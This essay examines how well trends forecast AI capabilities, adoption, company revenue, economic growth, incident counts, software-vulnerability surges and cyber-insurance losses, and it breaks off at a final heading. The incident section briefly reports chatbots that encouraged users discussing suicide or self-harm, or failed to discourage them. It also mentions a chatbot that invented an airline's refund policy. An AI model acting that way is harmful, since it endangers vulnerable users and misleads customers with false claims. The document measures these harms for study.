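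Developers have had some success in predicting a large model's test scores before training it. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI describes using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict how GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta first predicted how much probability its largest model would give to the correct answers on a science test, then used earlier models to convert that probability into a score. The forecast was only slightly too low.

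Other tests have resisted the method. The GPT-4 report describes one on which models got worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the pattern. In a multiple-choice test, the score also depends on how much probability the model gives to each wrong answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identified this as a reason why such scores are hard to forecast in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

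All these successes required an existing test with known answers, on which smaller models had at least some measurable success. Nobody had such a test for proving famous open theorems. Models' mathematical ability could have improved as smoothly as the first column of the table, and the results of 2026 would still have surprised everyone, because no one knew how many steps the problems required or how reliable the models were at each step.

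### Tasks that AI can't do yet

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) that extrapolation works best for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks it can't do at all, he prefers to reason from their difficulty, which he judges by how much computing power the human brain uses for them, how much training data exists, and how easily a developer can tell success from failure.

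His evidence is the record of people who extrapolated from the AI of their own day. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It omitted programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions, all of which were prominent by 2025. Economists had predicted in 2013 that computers would mainly do jobs that a programmer could fully specify, and deep learning soon proved them wrong. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives a similar example. In 2013, forecasters could have used existing scores to estimate how well computers would recognise speech in 2015, but not to predict that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

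Erdil's alternative is much less precise. He treats evolution as a search for a good learning algorithm and takes 10^45 operations as an upper limit for an equivalent search. Developers had already used between 10^26 and 10^30. If the true requirement is equally likely to fall at any power of ten between 10^30 and 10^45, and developers' computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, they would cover three of the 15, which gives a 20% chance of human-level AI. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the real figure should be significantly higher because developers have options that evolution lacked.

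That calculation depends almost entirely on the limits and on the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely, so it probably can't help anyone choose between 2028 and 2035. Still, the approach shows that a score of zero is weak evidence of a distant date, and it correctly suggested that AI might succeed at scientific reasoning sooner than people thought. It would also have been useful for mathematics, where human forecasters relied on how rarely anyone had solved the great problems.

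### The gap between benchmarks and the workplace

Even for tasks AI can do, a benchmark may not show how useful it will be at work. Naam argues that the gap between benchmark results and performance at work is enormous. Using internal company data, he finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his allowance for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Time horizons projected from the capability index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections from June to October.

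Several findings support him on the size of the gap. In a March 2026 study included in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Lee points out that real tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the work was done well. Transformer reports that about 34% of the tasks in METR's main set had public solutions, so some benchmark scores may reflect solutions that models saw in training.

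AI does especially badly when a project needs a long series of original ideas. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that each 1% improvement takes people about $2,500 of work. It gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each and had them start from a version that volunteers had already made very fast. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved it by about 1% and 1.5% respectively, while two older models made no gains distinguishable from random noise. AI could be the better value on small budgets, but people were the better value above some threshold, which METR put at $3,300 at most.

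Part of Naam's gap arises because the figures he compares are based on different people's working times. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam acknowledges that someone who knows it well can be up to ten times faster. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might therefore take one of METR's testers more than two and a half hours. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gap would be about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google. The benchmark figure is also uncertain, since METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone ran from 5 to 66 hours.

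His claim about slow growth is harder to accept. OpenAI's success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled to 46% between March and October. If those tasks typically take three hours, a METR-style curve through 80% at 16 minutes and 46% at three hours has a slope (β) of about 0.64, close to the value for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's own tasks. If the slope was the same in March, OpenAI's internal time horizon grew about fivefold in seven months, doubling every three months. With a β of 1, its doubling time would still have been under five months.

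This calculation is rough, since it combines Naam's adjusted figure with an unadjusted one and covers a longer period than his. But it suggests that the workplace trend may be about as steep as the benchmark trend but start lower. In that case, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. If Naam is right that the workplace trend is less steep, the delay will keep growing.

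In workplace records, unlike in benchmarks, the tasks change over time. As models improve, researchers give them harder and vaguer work, which keeps the success rate down even as ability rises. Researchers may also stop recording easy tasks separately once AI does them routinely. A company could correct for this by testing each new model on the same sample of real tasks.

The biggest difference between mathematics and office work is probably how easily answers can be checked. An AI with a 1% chance of finding a proof on each attempt has a 99% chance of finding at least one in 500 independent attempts, provided a computer can recognise a correct proof. If a manager has to read all 500 attempts, the same AI is useless. This helps explain how AI could solve famous mathematical problems in the same year that it failed a fifth of 16-minute office tasks. It also limits what we can infer about other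 work from the 2026 acceleration. Epoch AI found evidence of faster progress mainly in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to verify, and METR's estimate for Anthropic covers only well-specified tasks.

### Which capability questions a trend can answer

The table sorts some typical questions by how far a forecaster can rely on extrapolation. "Short range" means roughly a year.

| Question | Can a trend answer it? | Reason |
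|---|---|---|
| What will the top score on Epoch AI's public index be in six months? | Yes | The record is steady, and an error in the slope has little time to grow |
| How will the next model do on a fixed test where current ones score 30%? | Yes | Partial success shows where AI is on the curve |
| How long will METR's time horizon be? | Short range only | The slope has changed before, and small errors in it compound |
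| How low will OpenAI's pretraining loss go? | Short range only | A research backlog may run out, or AI may speed up the research further |
| How often will AI complete three-hour research tasks inside a company? | Short range only | The records are short, and staff keep changing the tasks |
| What will AI be able to do when loss reaches 0.68? | No | Nobody has a test for abilities that nobody has identified |
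| When will AI do a job on which it now scores zero? | No | There is no slope to measure, and success may depend on many steps going right |

A forecaster can sometimes make a hard question easier by breaking the task into steps and measuring AI's performance on each one. Based on the 100-step table, a forecaster might record how far AI gets before its first serious mistake on a job where it scores zero. If that distance doubles every few months, the forecaster can extrapolate the trend long before AI first completes the job. The method fails when nobody knows the steps, as with a proof that requires a new idea, or when AI finds a way to do the job without them.

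## Whether adoption and economic effects follow a curve

Once AI can do a task, people still have to start using it, learn to use it well and change how they work. Economists call this process diffusion. The share of people using a new technology usually follows an S-curve. The curve's ceiling may be far below 100%, and early data provide almost no information about where it is.

### Diffusion curves and the ceiling

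The simplest diffusion curve is the logistic. If x is the share using the technology and K is the ceiling, then

growth rate of x = r(1 − x/K)

x grows at a rate close to r while it is small, and its growth slows toward zero as it approaches the ceiling K. The table compares two values of K, with x starting at 1% and r set to 1 per year.

| Years | Ceiling of 20% | Ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|
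| 1 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 10% | 17% |
| 5 | 18% | 60% |

After one year, the curves are 0.2 percentage points apart, too little for a survey to detect. After five years, one is below a fifth of the total and the other is above half.

The Bass model, which the marketing researcher Frank Bass published in 1969, separates two reasons for adopting a product. Some people adopt it on their own initiative or because of advertising, at rate p, and others copy existing users, at rate q. If Y people have adopted so far and m eventually will, then

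new adopters per year = (p + qY/m)(m − Y) = pm + (q − p)Y − (q/m)Y²

Early sales give a fair estimate of pm and of q − p, but m appears separately only in the last term. When 5% of the eventual users have adopted, the last term is only about 5% as large as the middle one if p is much smaller than q, so ordinary noise can hide it.

For AI, the ceiling can also rise, because better models can do more kinds of work. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption in the United States "widespread but shallow". Workers in many occupations use AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half do. The rest might adopt it later, which would leave a lot of room for growth, or they might have good reasons not to use it.

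### Forecasts of AI use at work

The share of work hours assisted by AI depends on how many workers use it and how much each uses it. According to the FRED Blog, the share of US workers who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. If users work average hours, the rise in assisted hours from 4.1% to 6.3% means that AI assisted about 15% of their time at the start and 16% at the end, so most of the growth came from new users. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports a higher figure from Gallup, which found that 52% of workers used AI in their jobs but only 15% used it daily.

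The latest reading is lower, at 5.3% of work hours in August 2026, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which uses the same survey as the FRED Blog. The share was 5.2% early in the year, according to TechInformed. The tracker combines nine surveys with about 4,500 respondents each, so a swing of one percentage point may be noise. But including the August survey changes the forecast more than choosing between a straight line and an exponential does. It lowers the forecast for the end of 2030 from 12 or 13% to about 8% on a straight line, and from about 20% to about 10% at a constant growth rate.

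Reaching the expert panel's median of 18% in 2030 would now require growth of about a third every year, twice the pace since late 2024. Murphy and colleagues explain that the survey also showed the experts a misleading baseline of 2%, taken from an early version of the research. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and 4.1% is the midpoint of that range.

The baseline also affects how to score the panel's short-range forecast. Todd says most forecasters underestimated AI again, expecting 4% by the end of 2025 when the actual figure was 5.7%. But forecasters who had seen a baseline of 2% were predicting that the share would double. The share rose by about 40% from the corrected baseline, so they underestimated the level and overestimated the growth. Todd's own forecast of 12% by 2027 looks too high after the August reading, though he thinks it could still be right.

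### How companies count revenue

AI revenue has grown far faster than the use of AI at work. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from $6.5 billion a year at the start of 2025 to $105 billion a year in August 2026. Part of the difference may be that an AI agent that writes code overnight brings in revenue without adding to the hours people work with AI assistance.

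These figures are annualised revenue, which Epoch AI's *AI Companies* defines as recent revenue, such as the last month's, extrapolated over a year. OpenAI's version combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Annualised revenue can be much higher than what a growing company earned over the past 12 months.

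The companies also count sales through cloud providers differently. Anthropic counts everything the customer pays, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives. In September 2026, media reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue close to $70 billion. In October, OpenAI told investors that the September figure was almost $50 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) attributes the gap mainly to an attempt to produce a figure comparable with Anthropic's. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) adds that the higher figure included gross revenue from partnerships. The $20 billion difference equals about three and a half months of growth at OpenAI's usual rate, so the definition of revenue alone can determine whether a forecast turns out right.

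### Revenue forecasts and outcomes

*OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (Epoch AI, 2025) extrapolated OpenAI's revenue from $13 billion in August 2025, at 3.2-fold growth a year. Epoch AI also estimated when Anthropic would overtake OpenAI. The table compares these trend forecasts with people's judgements.

| Forecast of annualised revenue | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
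| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 (median of 421 people, a year ahead) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI's trend) | Over $20 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Leading AI companies at the end of 2026 (Todd) | $225 billion | Not yet due, but probably too high |
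| Date when Anthropic overtakes OpenAI (Epoch AI's trend) | August 2026, with a range from February 2026 to April 2027 | Second quarter of 2026, by quarterly revenue |

The 421 forecasters had volunteered for a survey and mostly expected rapid AI progress, yet their median forecast was about half the actual figure. They too had an outdated baseline. The survey gave them a figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on data from August 2024, but the figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI found that many had extrapolated growth of two- to threefold a year. Tripling the correct baseline gives only $19.2 billion, so the forecasters also underestimated growth, which was 4.8-fold.

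Todd's forecast of $225 billion has the opposite problem. Reuters' sources expected Anthropic to reach $100 billion by the end of the year, and OpenAI was at $50 billion in November. Other developers would have to supply most of the remaining $75 billion.

Adjusting the overtaking forecast for an apparent slowdown in Anthropic's growth would have made it less accurate. Epoch AI found weak evidence that this growth had slowed from tenfold a year to sevenfold, which would have moved the overtaking date to December. Both companies also expected slower growth in 2026. Instead, Anthropic went from $9 billion to $65 billion in the first seven months of that year, faster than even the tenfold trend.

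Researchers You and Bye think Anthropic's coding agents may have crossed a threshold of usefulness around the end of 2025. ChatGPT had a similar effect in 2023, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold. Growth slowed to threefold in 2024. If revenue grows only because more people adopt existing capabilities, growth should slow as the market fills up. But if each improvement in capability opens a new market, a new S-curve can start before the last one flattens. You and Bye calculate that growth of threefold a year would make the AI industry as large as today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but the calculation puts an upper limit on how long such growth could last without transforming the economy.

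### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November. Extending Epoch AI's 2025 trend matches the September figure almost exactly but gives $61 billion for November. Even threefold growth a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, gives $56 billion for November.

OpenAI's own forecasts, made with access to the company's accounts, had about the same error as a trend line fitted more than a year earlier. The November figure was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, which implies an outlook of about $62 billion. According to Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares y lleva dos meses* (2026), OpenAI had also told investors in early October to expect at least $70 billion by the end of the year, close to the trend's $68 billion.

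The stall doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI is close to its ceiling. Its second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, or about $27 billion a year, was also about 18% below the trend of $33 billion, although quarterly revenue isn't quite the same measure. Sales then surged after GPT-6 came out in September, and stalled when GPT-6.2 had a weaker reception. Revenue that rises in steps with each successful product will sometimes be flat for two months even if the long-run trend continues. OpenAI may also have lost customers to Anthropic, in which case the industry's total revenue could still have been growing.

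The trend was still useful for a forecast made in August 2025. Extrapolating it gave a figure that was 23% too high after 16 months, while assuming no change would have given one that was too low by a factor of nearly four. For a forecast made at the end of September 2026, assuming no change was more accurate than extrapolating the trend. Over a few months, product news can matter more than the growth rate.

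### Investment and energy

Companies sign contracts and start construction years before a data centre opens, so much of next year's investment and energy use is already settled. In September 2025, Mint's *OpenAI’s funding challenges loom over Oracle, Broadcom deal spree* reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years. OpenAI's commitments now total around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Forecasters can also count building sites, chip orders and grid connections, but they have no equivalent count for next year's subscribers.

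Forecasters disagree less about physical quantities such as data centre capacity than about work hours. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the world's largest data centres to have a capacity of 92 gigawatts at the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. Superforecasters expected 86 and the public 83, whereas for work hours the experts' median was almost twice the public's. The International Energy Agency's projections for capacity range from 62 to 108 gigawatts. Agreement doesn't make a forecast accurate, but forecasts of physical quantities are also easier to check against each other. The experts expect AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030, up from about 1%. At today's consumption, 7% is roughly 34 gigawatts on average, so the two forecasts are consistent only if AI in the United States uses more than a third of the forecast capacity.

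Investment forecasts need as much care with definitions as revenue forecasts do. The panel's median expert expected global private investment in AI to double from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion in 2030. That series leaves out spending by publicly traded companies and spending on data centres, so even a perfect forecast of it could miss most of the money. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone had $412 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, according to TechInformed.

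Contracts are less reliable beyond a year or two. Spread evenly over four years, OpenAI's commitments come to about $190 billion a year, nearly four times its annualised revenue. If revenue doesn't catch up, OpenAI will have to borrow, raise money from investors or renegotiate.

### Why growth forecasts differ so much

Economists' forecasts for output range from a barely visible gain to growth faster than any in history. A well-known modest estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the calculation as follows:

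- Language models could affect about 20% of tasks, measured by wages.
- Automation would be worth the cost for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks.
- It would cut labour costs on these tasks by about 30%. Labour is about half of the total cost, so the total falls by 15%.
- A 15% fall in cost raises productivity on these tasks by 1/0.85 − 1, or 17.6%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure.

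Tom Davidson reached a very different conclusion in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He judged it plausible that world output would grow by 30% a year at some point this century, about ten times the recent rate. Epoch AI's GATE model has a similar mechanism, in which investment in computing power lets AI do more tasks, raising output and paying for further investment.

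Today this loop is weak because new machines need workers, and companies can't manufacture people. If AI could do all the work, companies could build more workers. Suppose an AI worker costs as much to build as it produces in a year, its owners reinvest half of the output, and a tenth of the AI workers wear out each year. Output then grows by 50% − 10% = 40% a year, even if the technology never improves. If AI also does the research, the growth rate can rise too.

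The forecasts differ mainly because they assume different limits on how much human work, including research, AI will eventually be able to do. Acemoglu's calculation covers the tasks that existing kinds of AI could affect. In the explosive models, the set of tasks grows to include nearly all of them. Suppose AI does a share s of all work at no cost, people move to the remaining tasks, and the economy needs every task in fixed proportions. Output can then rise to at most 1/(1 − s) times its original level.

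| Share of work automated | Largest possible rise in output | Extra growth per year, if it takes ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 25% | 2.3% |
| 50% | Twofold | 7% |
| 90% | Tenfold | 26% |
| 99% | 100-fold | 58% |

Raising the share of work that is automated from 90% to 99% matters far more than raising it from 5% to 20%. Erdil accepts Acemoglu's figure as a reasonable estimate for a better version of today's language models, but expects that over ten years AI will take on many tasks it can't do at all now. A sceptic can answer that the last tenth of work may resist automation for decades because it is physical, the law requires a person, or customers prefer one.

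Averaging the two kinds of forecast hides this disagreement. Suppose there is an 80% chance that output grows by 2% a year and a 20% chance that it grows by 30%. The average is 7.6%, which neither theory predicts. A government that planned for 7.6% growth would have borrowed far too much in the slow case and would be unprepared for mass automation in the fast one. The result also depends on whether growth rates or output levels are averaged. Ten years of 7.6% growth doubles output, but averaging the two possible levels of output after ten years gives a 3.7-fold rise. Tracking how much work AI can do without people would show which case is becoming more likely.

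### Measured effects so far

Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026. According to TechInformed, a March working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta found productivity gains in some sectors, especially high-skill services and finance, and limited job losses overall. Young workers may be an exception, as Murphy and colleagues cite evidence that entry-level hiring has fallen significantly in the occupations most exposed to AI. When the panel made its forecasts, people with a year's experience or less made up about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies, down from 15% in 2023. Some panellists blamed AI for the drop, and others blamed the wider economy. The median expert expects the share to change little through 2040.

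Spending on AI has had a clearer economic effect than using it. The economist Jason Furman estimated that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of US growth in the first half of 2025. Most of that came from buying equipment and software, so it is not evidence that AI had made other businesses more productive.

Workers' estimates suggest larger gains than the official statistics do. In August 2026, US workers reported that AI saved them time equal to 2.1% of all work hours. If they used all that time productively, and labour is half of total cost, output would rise by about 1%, which is already more than Acemoglu's estimate for a whole decade. Either people overestimate the time they save, or much of it isn't turning into extra output, or his estimate is too low.

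None of this rules out explosive growth later. The models that predict explosive growth also predict small effects while AI does only a small share of the work, so the early data fit both theories, just as they fit both logistic curves.

### Where the tail matters

Most adoption questions have thin tails, but the gains to individual companies do not. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* describes 34 AI startups with combined annualised revenue of nearly $80 billion. Anthropic had about half, while the other 33, including OpenAI, averaged only $1.2 billion. A good forecast of the industry's total revenue is therefore little help to an investor who has to pick one company, or to a government that relies on taxing the winners.

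The other danger is a sharp fall in investment. The same few companies buy from, lend to and own shares in one another, so a problem at one can spread. After the report on OpenAI's flat revenue, shares in SoftBank, a large investor in the company, fell by as much as 10% in Tokyo, according to Reuters' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*. OpenAI was by then seeking $20 billion from investors, down from at least $30 billion. If it could pay for only half of its computing commitments, suppliers would lose about $375 billion of orders, nearly as much as the five big technology companies spent in 2025.

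Forecasters can't estimate the likelihood of a sudden fall in AI investment from its steady growth, because the contracts that keep spending steady also let problems build up. A bank or supplier can instead work out what it would lose if its largest AI customer stopped paying, and limit its exposure to an amount it could survive losing.

### Which method suits which economic question

The ranges in the table are rough judgements based on the forecasts above.

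| Question | Method | Useful range |
|---|---|---|
| What share of US work hours will AI assist? | A trend through several surveys, then diffusion curves with different ceilings | About a year for the trend; a wide range of outcomes after that |
| How much revenue will the leading AI companies earn together? | Trend extrapolation, with a fixed accounting method | About a year |
| How much will one company earn next quarter? | Judgement about its products and rivals, checked against the trend | A few months |
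| How much data-centre capacity will open? | A count of contracts and construction sites, with allowance for delays | Two or three years |
| How much will AI change national output or employment? | Base rates and official statistics | A year or two |
| How large will the economy be in 2040? | Separate forecasts for partial and near-complete automation, with a probability for each | No reliable single figure |
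| How much would a collapse in AI investment cost a lender? | Stress tests and limits on exposure | Any, without predicting the date |

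## Whether the size and frequency of AI harms can be forecast

The harm AI does in a year depends on how many harmful events happen and how bad each one is. Forecasters can count events, and counts often change gradually enough to extrapolate. Severity is harder to forecast, because a single event can do more harm than all the others combined and the largest harms people worry about have never happened.

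### What an incident count measures

Two public databases collect reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. The OECD figure is higher partly because the monitor's software can count one event several times if articles about it appear more than four days apart.

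A harmful event enters an incident database only after six steps. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and report it. The people who run the database must then find the report and judge it relevant. If half of the events that reach each step pass it, 1.6% enter the database. If 60% pass each step, 4.7% do, so the count roughly triples even though AI is doing no more harm.

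The filters also make some harms more likely to be recorded than others. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that the media prefer surprising or controversial cases, and that volunteers submit only a small fraction of those to the AI Incident Database, almost all of them in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, adds that such databases overrepresent large companies from English-speaking countries. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) predicts that databases will undercount slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, because they rarely produce a single event to report.

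The share of AI incidents that a database includes changes as journalists become more interested in AI, which distorts the growth rate as well as the count. A database that always included 2% of incidents would still show the right growth rate, so its bias wouldn't matter much for forecasting. Mengesha and colleagues tested for this distortion using conversations in which US users talk to a chatbot about suicide or self-harm, and the chatbot encourages them or fails to discourage them.

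| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching reports in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Harmful cases those reports describe | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | At least 5,000-fold |
| Matching reports in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10-fold |
| OECD cases without duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |
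| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |

The enormous jump in the second row comes from two reports that each describe a large number of users or chatbots. The last two rows combine user numbers with OpenAI's figures on how often such conversations happen and how often its models respond badly. By these estimates, more conversations went wrong in 2025, but the share that went wrong fell from 60% to 33%. The estimates assume that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. After allowing for such uncertainties, Mengesha and colleagues estimate only a 59% probability that use is rising while harm per use is falling.

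A forecaster should extrapolate use and harm per use separately. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that incidents involving leading AI models doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew about 4.5-fold a year. Incidents per use therefore fell by about 56% a year. If they kept falling at that rate while growth in use slowed to twofold a year, the yearly number of incidents would fall by about 11%, whereas extrapolating the past trend in incidents would predict a doubling. Trout and colleagues warn that their data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions.

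### The 2026 surge in software vulnerabilities

Software flaws are better documented than AI incidents because authorised organisations give each disclosed flaw a catalogue number, known as a CVE. By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

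Forecasters raised their estimates of the number of CVEs in 2026 several times during the year, but the estimates were still too low. In February, FIRST, an international association of security teams, published a median forecast of 59,427, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). Gamblin then fitted a new model to data up to April and projected 65,632 (*CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, 2026). By September, experts expected 96,000 (Greig, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, 2026). The count rose from about 67,000 in September to more than 96,000 within two months, an increase of roughly 16,000 a month. At that pace the year will end at about 125,000, just above the top of FIRST's interval.

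FIRST's wide interval was still much more useful than its median of 59,427 flaws. FIRST said that 70,000 to 100,000 flaws were "entirely possible", according to Computer Weekly (2026), and a security team that planned for that range would have coped better than one that planned for the median.

Gamblin found that two organisations accounted for most of the unexpected flaws in the first part of the surge, from January to April. GitHub, which hosts software projects, catalogued 4,313, up from 785 in the same months of 2025, partly by numbering flaws it had already listed elsewhere. VulnCheck's count rose from 26 to 837. Gamblin reasonably concluded that the catalogue was expanding faster than the number of newly discovered flaws. But by July companies were finding far more flaws themselves. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports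 that Google fixed 433 in one update to its Chrome browser, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier. A forecaster who correctly attributed the early surge to cataloguing, and so expected it to fade once GitHub had cleared its backlog, would have been badly wrong about the rest of the year.

Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) compares the number of flaws VulnCheck adds to its list of known exploited flaws with the number disclosed in the same period. This ratio fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. It was still about 1.4% in November, by which time VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to the list that year, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026).

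A steady share means that the number of exploited flaws is growing as fast as the number of disclosures. Garrity counted 495 exploited flaws in the first half of the year, or about 83 a month. If VulnCheck counted the same way afterwards, it added 868 in the next four and a half months, or more than 190 a month. Among other records, the US government's catalogue showed no rise by July, but Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025.

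Flaws that people find with AI don't seem individually more dangerous than other flaws. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 that Garrity could identify, though with so few cases the underlying share could be from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The figure may also rise, because attackers sometimes start using a flaw long after its disclosure.

For the next year or so, a forecaster can reasonably estimate how many security flaws attackers will exploit by extrapolating the number disclosed, multiplying by a range for the share exploited, and leaving a wide interval. This won't show how much damage attackers will do, because a flaw might affect a single shop or thousands of companies.

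### How large cyber losses get

Researchers have more data on severity for cyberattacks than for any other harm that AI might make worse. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) studied how many people's personal data were lost in each incident and found a tail index α of 0.7 ± 0.1. The index was the same across types and sizes of organisation.

When α is below 1, the largest event dominates the total. In n events, the expected number above a size x is n(x/L)^(−α), where L is the smallest size. The largest event is roughly the size at which this number falls to one, x = L·n^(1/α). With α at 0.7, doubling the number of incidents therefore makes both the largest incident and the total about 2.7 times as big.

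Financial losses may have a thinner tail. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) fitted a generalized Pareto tail to the losses reported in cybercrime complaints. It estimated ξ, the inverse of α, at 0.81 to 0.85, so α is about 1.2 and the mean is finite. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) used a commercial database of losses from 2008 to 2020. The average loss was 47 times the median for 719 malicious data breaches and about 13 times the median for 175 accidental disclosures. For some kinds of loss, its estimates were consistent with an infinite mean.

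These results conflict less than they seem to. If the cost of a breach is proportional to the number of people affected raised to a power c, and the number of people has a tail index of α, then the cost has a tail index of α/c. For example, if a breach that affects twice as many people costs only 50% more, c is 0.58, and an index of 0.7 for people corresponds to 1.2 for cost. This may explain the difference, although the samples also come from different places and years.

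The shape of the tail is less certain than any single estimate suggests. For hacking breaches since 2014, *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that a lognormal distribution and a Pareto distribution with a maximum fitted equally well, much as statisticians found with epidemics. It also found that the largest breaches were growing over time, while breaches in general were not. A tail fitted to the whole period would therefore understate the risk at its end.

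The table shows what the two values of α would mean for an insurer. The last two rows are averages over losses above $1 million.

| | α = 0.7 | α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in a typical year's total if attacks double | 2.7-fold | Slightly more than 2-fold |
| Average loss, with no upper limit | Infinite | $6 million |
| Average payout, if the policy pays at most $50 million | $8.4 million | $3.7 million |

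If AI only makes attacks more common, the first row gives a rough forecast of the extra damage. But AI might also let attackers hit many organisations at once, which would change the tail of the damage distribution. These studies all predate attacks by capable AI agents, so they can't show how large that change would be.

### How insurers are responding

Insurers have mostly responded to AI by excluding it or capping what they pay. Since January 2026, standard forms have let US insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Some insurers sell specialist policies for AI failures, but Trout and colleagues put the limits on these policies at $50 million or less, one or two orders of magnitude below what the largest companies will want. Trout and colleagues also expect private insurers to cover almost nothing in catastrophes that cost more than $50 billion.

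Insurers also face the risk of many customers failing together, since three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of business use. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 1% yearly chance of a serious failure. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims every year. If all the customers rely on one model and fail together, it will get no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second case. For this reason, Trout and colleagues recommend that ordinary policies exclude faults in the underlying model.

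They also see signs that the tail of AI losses is getting fatter. In a well-known 2022 case, a chatbot invented an airline's refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false AI-written claims that the company said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. These examples are weak evidence, because the largest loss tends to grow with the number of incidents even when the tail stays the same. If incidents quadruple and α is 1.2, the largest loss in a typical year roughly triples. Trout also works for a company that maintains a safety standard for AI agents, so he has an interest in persuading insurers that they need one.

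The recommendation to test AI systems directly is stronger, because loss records go out of date quickly, while an insurer can test the system a customer is using now. Trout and colleagues cite nuclear power, where insurers set accurate prices by the 1970s with very little loss data. An insurer of AI would need tests that reveal failures too rare to show up in a few hundred trials.

### Predicting rare failures from a small test

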